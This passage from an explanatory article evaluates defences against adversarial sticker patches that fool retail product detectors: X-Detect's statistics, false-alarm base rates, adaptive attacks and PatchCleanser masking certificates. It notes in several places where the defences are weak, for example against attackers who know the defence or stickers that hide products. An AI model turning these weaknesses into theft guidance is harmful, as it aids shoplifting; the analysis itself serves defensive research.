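The other runs the shop's own detector again on altered copies of the picture. X-Detect blurs the picture, sharpens it, adds noise, darkens it, and slightly changes it with a program normally used to transfer artistic styles. It then adds up the class scores. The scores below are invented for illustration.

| Altered copy | Wine score | Banana score |
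|---|---|---|
| Blurred | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Sharpened | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Noise added | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Darkened | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Style changed | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Sum | 2.6 | 1.6 |

The sticker still fools the system after the image is sharpened, but the overall result is "wine" and the check raises an alarm. An attacker can weaken this check by using expectation over transformation, which prepares the sticker for some of the same alterations.

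The voting version of X-Detect adds up the class scores from both checks and picks the class with the highest total. The two-step version saves time by running the check on altered copies first and the key-point check only if the first raises an alarm. The next table gives the results from the cart for patches made with full access to the detector and for patches tested on detectors unknown to the attacker. "Caught" is the share of videos with a successful attack that set off the alarm, and "false" is the share of videos without a patch that did.

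| Defence | Full access: caught | Full access: false | Unknown model: caught | Unknown model: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key points only | 98% | 30% | 95% | 31% |
| Altered copies only | 89% | 7% | 77% | 7% |
| X-Detect, voting | 92% | 0% | 85% | 4% |
| X-Detect, two-step | 88% | 0% | 75% | 2% |
| Segment and Complete | 40% | 32% | 45% | 42% |
| Ad-YOLO | 13% | 0% | 10% | 10% |

The key-point check catches nearly every attack but also flags almost a third of honest customers' products. Combining the checks removes most of those false alarms but misses moderately more attacks. X-Detect took about 0.4 seconds per video, which was slower than the other two defences but probably still fast enough to stop a customer before payment. It can also show staff the matching key points or altered pictures that triggered an alarm, which helps them avoid wrongly accusing someone.

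In the paper's abstract and again in the journal version, Hofman and colleagues claim 0% false alarms in all attack scenarios, but the 4% contradicts this. The false-alarm rate varied with the attacker's knowledge because the team used different detectors for each level of knowledge, and X-Detect's alarm depends on whether it agrees with the detector it is protecting. False alarms come from videos without a patch, so a retailer's rate would depend on which detector it uses, whatever attackers know.

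The catch rates count only attacks that had already fooled the detector. When attackers had full access to the model, 80% of attacks succeeded and the voting version missed 8% of those, so 0.80 * 0.08 = 6.4% of all attempts succeeded and went undetected. For attackers who did not know the model, the figure is 0.28 * 0.15 = 4.2%. Repeated thefts raise the chance of an alarm, but by less than if each attempt were independent, because a sticker that has been missed once is probably more likely than average to be missed again.

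### What a 4% false-alarm rate means in practice

Attacks with adversarial stickers are rare, if they happen at all, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose a chain of shops handles a million baskets, 100 of which contain a product with a working sticker. To keep the sum simple, treat each basket as one video. With the voting version's results for unknown models, the alarms are

real: 100 * 0.85 = 85

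false: 999,900 * 0.04 = about 40,000

Only about one alarm in 470 is real, so staff who respond to an alarm will almost always find an innocent customer, even though the system catches 85% of attacks and wrongly flags only about 4% of honest customers. The two-step version would give 75 real alarms and about 20,000 false ones, or one real alarm in 270.

The versions with no false alarms are better, but the test was too small to show that their true rate is zero. The team had about 1,700 videos without a patch. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the probability of no false alarms in these videos is (1 − p)^1700. This equals 5% when p is 0.18%, so the result is compatible with any rate from zero to about 0.18%. At 0.18%, a million baskets would produce about 1,800 false alarms and 92 real ones, so about one alarm in 20 would be real. The calculation treats the videos as independent, but they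 showed only 20 products, so the upper limit for a full supermarket may be higher.

Each video also showed a single product going into the cart, but real baskets often hold several. If each item independently had a 4% chance of causing a false alarm, a basket of ten items would set off at least one false alarm about 34% of the time (1 − 0.96^10). A shop could tolerate a fairly high rate if an alarm only prompted the customer to scan a barcode, but not if it alerted security staff.

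### Attackers who know about the defence

Testing a defence with patches that weren't designed to defeat it shows only how well it works against attackers who don't know about it. The results can be misleading. For example, Liu and colleagues attacked the smoothing methods in the first table by calculating gradients as if the defence returned the picture unchanged, and this simple approximation cancelled most of the protection.

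Early defences against patches relied on rules of thumb, such as smoothing areas of high contrast, and other researchers later showed that they failed against attackers who knew how the defences worked. Defences against faint changes to whole pictures have often failed in the same way. Their inventors had usually reported good results, sometimes even against attacks they considered strong.

Hofman and colleagues tested adaptive attacks, which many earlier teams had not. They wrote one attack for each of the two checks and a third for both together. To beat the key-point check, they rewarded patterns that made the cut-out object share more key points with a stored example of the target product. To beat the check that uses altered copies, they added the same blurring, noise and other changes to the search, so that the patch would work on those copies too. With X-Detect at its normal settings,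 none of these searches produced a patch that both fooled the detector and escaped the defence. The team then relaxed the defence's settings inside the search to get usable patches.

The resulting patches fooled the shop's detector in 99%, 89% and 53% of cases, respectively. The voting version of X-Detect caught 92%, 96% and 95% of them, with no false alarms. Hofman and colleagues write that X-Detect caught at least 92% of adaptive attacks, although their detailed results include several rates of 90% for other versions. They conclude that evading X-Detect is not possible.

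That conclusion is too strong, because the failed search tested only one method. Counts of matching key points change in jumps, so they give a gradient-based search little guidance, and another kind of search might do better. The results also suggest that the adaptive attacks were weak. An attacker who knows the defence should do at least as well as one who doesn't, because they can always ignore it. Yet 8% of the ordinary full-access patches escaped the voting version, compared with 5% of the patches designed to beat both checks.

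The trials also covered only attacks in which the detector still drew a box but gave it the wrong label. In the mock shop, printed patches hid products far more often than they changed a label. X-Detect's results don't show how it would handle a bottle that the detector fails to detect.

A shopper who doesn't know the shop's detector probably doesn't know its defence either, so X-Detect might work well for some time. But the team has published X-Detect's code, and a retailer can't count on attackers staying ignorant of a product that many shops use.

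### Certified masking, step by step

A certified defence comes with a proof that no patch up to a stated size can change the output on a given picture, even if the attacker knows everything about the model and the defence. Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, offer such a proof for any image classifier. Their method covers parts of the picture with masks and looks at how the label changes. (Xiang also led the work on receptive fields described earlier.)

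The masks must be large enough and close enough together that at least one covers the whole sticker, wherever it is. For a picture n pixels wide, a sticker up to p pixels wide and k masks in each row, the distance between neighbouring masks and their width are

distance = (n − p + 1) / k, rounded up

width = p + distance − 1

Suppose a picture is 224 pixels wide, the sticker is 32 pixels wide (about 2% of the picture's area) and each row has six masks. The left edges of neighbouring masks are then (224 − 32 + 1) / 6 pixels apart, rounded up to 33, and each mask is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64 pixels wide. Neighbouring masks overlap by 31 pixels, one less than the sticker's width, so a sticker that extends past the right edge of one mask fits entirely inside the next. Six rows of six make 36 masks.

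Now suppose the classifier labels a bottle with a sticker as "banana". The defence, called double masking, proceeds as follows.

1. It makes 36 copies of the picture, each with one mask, and classifies them all. Say 34 copies give "banana". In one copy the mask covers the whole sticker, and the label is "wine". In another it covers half the sticker, and the label is "vinegar".

2. If all 36 labels agreed, the defence would output that label and stop. They don't, so it examines each label that differs from the majority.

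3. It takes the "vinegar" copy and adds each of the 36 masks in turn as a second mask. Part of the sticker is still visible in this copy, but one of the second masks covers all of it, and the label there changes to "wine". The labels disagree, so the defence discards "vinegar".

4. It does the same with the "wine" copy. The first mask has already removed the sticker, so the second masks only cover ordinary parts of the picture. All 36 labels are "wine", and the defence outputs "wine".

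5. If no minority label had passed this test, the defence would have output the majority label.

The proof requires the classifier to label the same picture without a sticker as "wine" under every possible pair of masks. There are 666 combinations, counting each mask paired with itself. If this condition holds, the defence can't output a wrong label. A wrong label can't be unanimous in the first round, because at least one mask removes the sticker and restores "wine". It can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks also removes the sticker. If it were the majority label, "wine" would be a minority label and pass the second round, so the defence would output "wine" first.

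### How much the proof covers

With a vision transformer, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly, compared with 84.8% for the same model without the defence. The proof held against any square patch covering 2% of the area for 62.1% of the test pictures, and for 96.4% on an easier set with ten classes. The remaining pictures have no guarantee, but they are not necessarily vulnerable.

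The guarantee weakens as the patch grows. It covered 46.1% of a sample of ImageNet pictures for patches of 64 by 64 pixels (8% of the area) and 20.5% for patches of 112 by 112 (25%). A sticker 50 millimetres square takes up about 11% of a picture cropped tightly to a bottle 75 millimetres wide and 300 tall, which is between those two sizes. An attacker might also use several stickers. In a test on 500 pictures, two patches of 1% each reduced the certified share from 63.2% to 45.8%, even with masks adapted for two patches.

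A shop also can't get a certificate for the bottle in front of its camera, because checking the condition requires knowing the correct label and having a picture without the sticker. The certified share is therefore an estimate, based on test pictures, of how often the defence would hold. It may be lower when products look alike, because a mask over the bottle's label could make one wine look like another, and a single such mistake rules out the certificate.

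The defence is also slow. With 36 masks, it took an average of 672 milliseconds per picture on one graphics processor. A camera running at 30 frames a second takes 20 more pictures in that time. A version with fewer masks took 79 milliseconds but certified only 44.3% of pictures. Xiang and colleagues suggest checking only some of the frames in a video. Na and colleagues also note that current defences are limited in real-time systems.

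### Results from 2025 and 2026

*PatchDEMUX* (2025) still described PatchCleanser as the state of the art for classifiers that give one label per picture, and extended double masking to models that give several. Later that year, *CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the two rounds of masking with one. It places the masks so that every possible patch lies completely inside a fixed number of them, say four. If the labels disagree and one label appears exactly four times, the defence outputs that label. The number of runs grows in proportion to the number of masks, whereas in the worst case double masking needs the square of that number. The team reports certified shares up to 13.4 percentage points higher than PatchCleanser's on standard picture collections, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy.

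*Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) tested PatchCleanser on German traffic signs, using only digital patches. For patches covering 2.4% of the area, the original PatchCleanser certified only 4.8% of pictures with a ResNet-50 and 1.7% with another convolutional network. The models had never learned to recognise partly masked signs. Training on masked pictures raised these shares to 60.0% and 53.5%. Without that training, PatchCleanser slightly lowered accuracy under actual attacks, from 76.6% to 74.6% for the ResNet-50. A product recognition model would probably need the same training.

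A search found no figures from 2025 or 2026 that could be used to rank defences that lack a proof. Teams use different pictures, attacks and measures. *IPG* (2025) calls comprehensive protection against patches an elusive goal.

### Why a guarantee for classifiers does not cover a detector

PatchCleanser and CertMask protect classifiers, but the smart cart and the mock shop used object detectors. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) is a certified defence for detectors. It draws a set of horizontal and vertical lines across the picture. For each line, it blacks out one side and runs the detector on the other, then does the reverse. Some of these partial pictures exclude the patch, whatever its shape and size, and the detector can often still find the object in them. ObjectSeeker then removes duplicate detections and adds the remaining objects to the detector's ordinary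 output. This lowers performance on clean pictures by about 1%.

The guarantee covers attacks that hide objects. If a bottle is certified and the patch stays within the stated limits, the output will contain at least one box that covers part of the bottle and has the label "wine". The output may also contain boxes with wrong labels. If a sticker makes the detector label the bottle "banana" in the full picture, ObjectSeeker keeps that box and adds one labelled "wine" from a partial picture. The shop's software would then need a rule for whether to charge for the wine, the banana or both.
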